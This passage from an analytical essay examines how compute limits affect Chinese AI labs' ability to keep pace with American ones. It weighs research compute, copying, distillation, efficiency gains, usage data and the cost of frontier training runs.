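If R&D compute halves and labour stays the same, progress slows to 0.5^0.45, or 73%, of its former speed, and the company falls about three months further behind its old path every year. The exponents are a modelling choice, and nobody has measured them for a Chinese company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's research had sped up and that AI accounted for 80% of the gain. Tadepalli applied the formula to this finding and, after allowing for the extra computing power that Anthropic would have bought to keep up with its faster researchers, put AI's share below half.

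Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers whether laboratories with a tenth of the computing power can compete at the frontier, and doubts that they can invent better methods faster than their richer rivals, because testing whether a method works at large scale takes a lot of computation. Richer laboratories can also pay researchers more, and they have produced many of the important advances, including reasoning models.

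Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves about 10% of the computation in a tiny run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A laboratory that can run only small experiments might try such a method, see almost no benefit and drop it. Lin Junyang described something similar when he recalled that Qwen tested its ideas on a 1.8-billion-parameter model.

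Chinese companies had much less computing power than American ones even before the new rule. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. This matches Wang's ratio of seven to one. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening. Epoch AI thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years. It adds that the leading American companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research, and that this advantage will probably grow.

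### How companies catch up with less

Chinese models are much less far behind than computing power alone would predict. A company with a tenth of a rival's training compute would need more than two years to reach the rival's current level if its compute tripled each year (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 = 2.1). R1 was released about four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1 and came close to o1 on some benchmarks, with about a tenth of the training compute by Epoch AI's estimates.

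Greenblatt's formula has the same problem. It implies that a laboratory with a tenth of the R&D compute and equal staff should progress about a third as fast. But scaling01 fitted slopes of 13.8 points a year for Moonshot and 16.2 for Z.ai, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. This is probably because the formula describes finding new methods, while Chinese companies also copy others' methods.

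Copying takes less compute because followers already know that the approach works. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models were possible, several laboratories produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. A follower has to work out the missing details and then complete its own training run, perhaps for three months, while the leaders keep working. Richer laboratories can also copy poorer ones, easily when the poorer ones publish their models and methods, as DeepSeek does.

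Distillation favours the followers more clearly. It lets a smaller model learn in a few examples what the stronger one learned through expensive trial and error. DeepSeek trained several Qwen2.5 models on R1's output, and Epoch AI compares their results:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
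| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for distillation, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but it considers the evidence poor and doubts that the reduction reaches tenfold. Distilled models tend to do worse outside the tasks they trained on, and distillation can't fully replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

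These savings don't automatically offset a loss of training chips in 2026. Chinese companies were already distilling and copying when they were four to seven months behind, so that gap already reflects the benefit. To make up for halved training compute, they would have to get more out of those methods than before. Reuters' account of GLM-5.5 suggests they are getting less. The leading laboratories can also protect their best models completely by not releasing them.

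Improving efficiency is a more durable way to catch up, because no foreign company can take the gains away. Companies with few chips have a strong reason to try designs that save computation, even risky ones, and a failed experiment wastes less computation than it would at a laboratory with much larger runs. DeepSeek's compressed attention came from such an effort. Patel and Han's results suggest that better data improves efficiency even more than better models do. Preparing that data also takes computation, but much of it is inference, which suits the chips China has.

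### Revenue and data from users

Serving users can also help pay for the next model. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai had at most 332 million yuan of revenue left after the cost of its cloud service, about a sixth of what it spent on research and development. So far, then, serving has helped Z.ai mainly by showing investors that people will pay for its models. Tencent needs the money less because it can fund research from games and advertising. Neither company can use extra revenue to buy the best Nvidia chips as long as Washington and Beijing keep them out of China.

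Usage data may be worth more, especially from agents. When an agent fixes a bug, its record includes the request, every step it took and whether the tests passed. A developer with permission to use these records can learn which tasks its model fails at and turn them into exercises for reinforcement learning. A developer that stopped serving users in order to train models would lose this data.

However, the benefit goes to whichever company runs the model, which is often not the one that developed it. If Tencent runs a Z.ai or Moonshot model for WorkBuddy on its own servers, it sees what users ask for and where the model fails. That may help Tencent's next Hunyuan model more than the next GLM or Kimi.

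### What Anthropic's 10^26 figure changes

McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms and said outsiders had overestimated how much computation Claude needed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day by Anthropic's chief science officer, contains the company's record of how well its models predict text after pre-training.

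This weakens a common argument that Chinese companies can't keep up because they can't carry out large enough final training runs. If fewer than 10^26 operations are enough for some frontier models, a large Chinese company could obtain the necessary cluster. The 100,000 chips that Tencent leased from Oracle could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days, if they match the H100 and run at 40% of peak speed. At 25% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $225 million, less than 3% of Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

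The argument from research compute still holds, because those $225 million are less than 6% of the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic could train a frontier model with so little computation because it had learned from years of experiments which data, design and training methods to use. A rival without that knowledge would get a weaker model from the same 10^26 operations. IT之家 reports that McCandlish himself called computing power an important foundation of AI research, and said he expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

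The statement could even make research compute look more important. If final runs used most of the compute needed to develop a model, a Chinese company could protect its next model by reserving enough chips for one run and giving the rest to users. If the advantage comes from experiments, that policy would keep releases on schedule for a while, but model quality would slip. The queues for experiments that researchers described in November may be an early sign of such a policy.

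MiniMax's position is worse than Tencent's. In 2025 it was spending about $190 million a year on all its R&D compute, which would not have paid for one run of 10^26 operations at those prices. The start-ups could not afford final runs of that size even if they knew all of Anthropic's methods.

Final training runs may also become a barrier for the larger companies again. Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model to January 2027, and Nesov guesses the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. Tencent's 100,000 leased chips would need more than 14 months for a run of that size, and Oracle may need an American licence from February 2027 to keep providing them.
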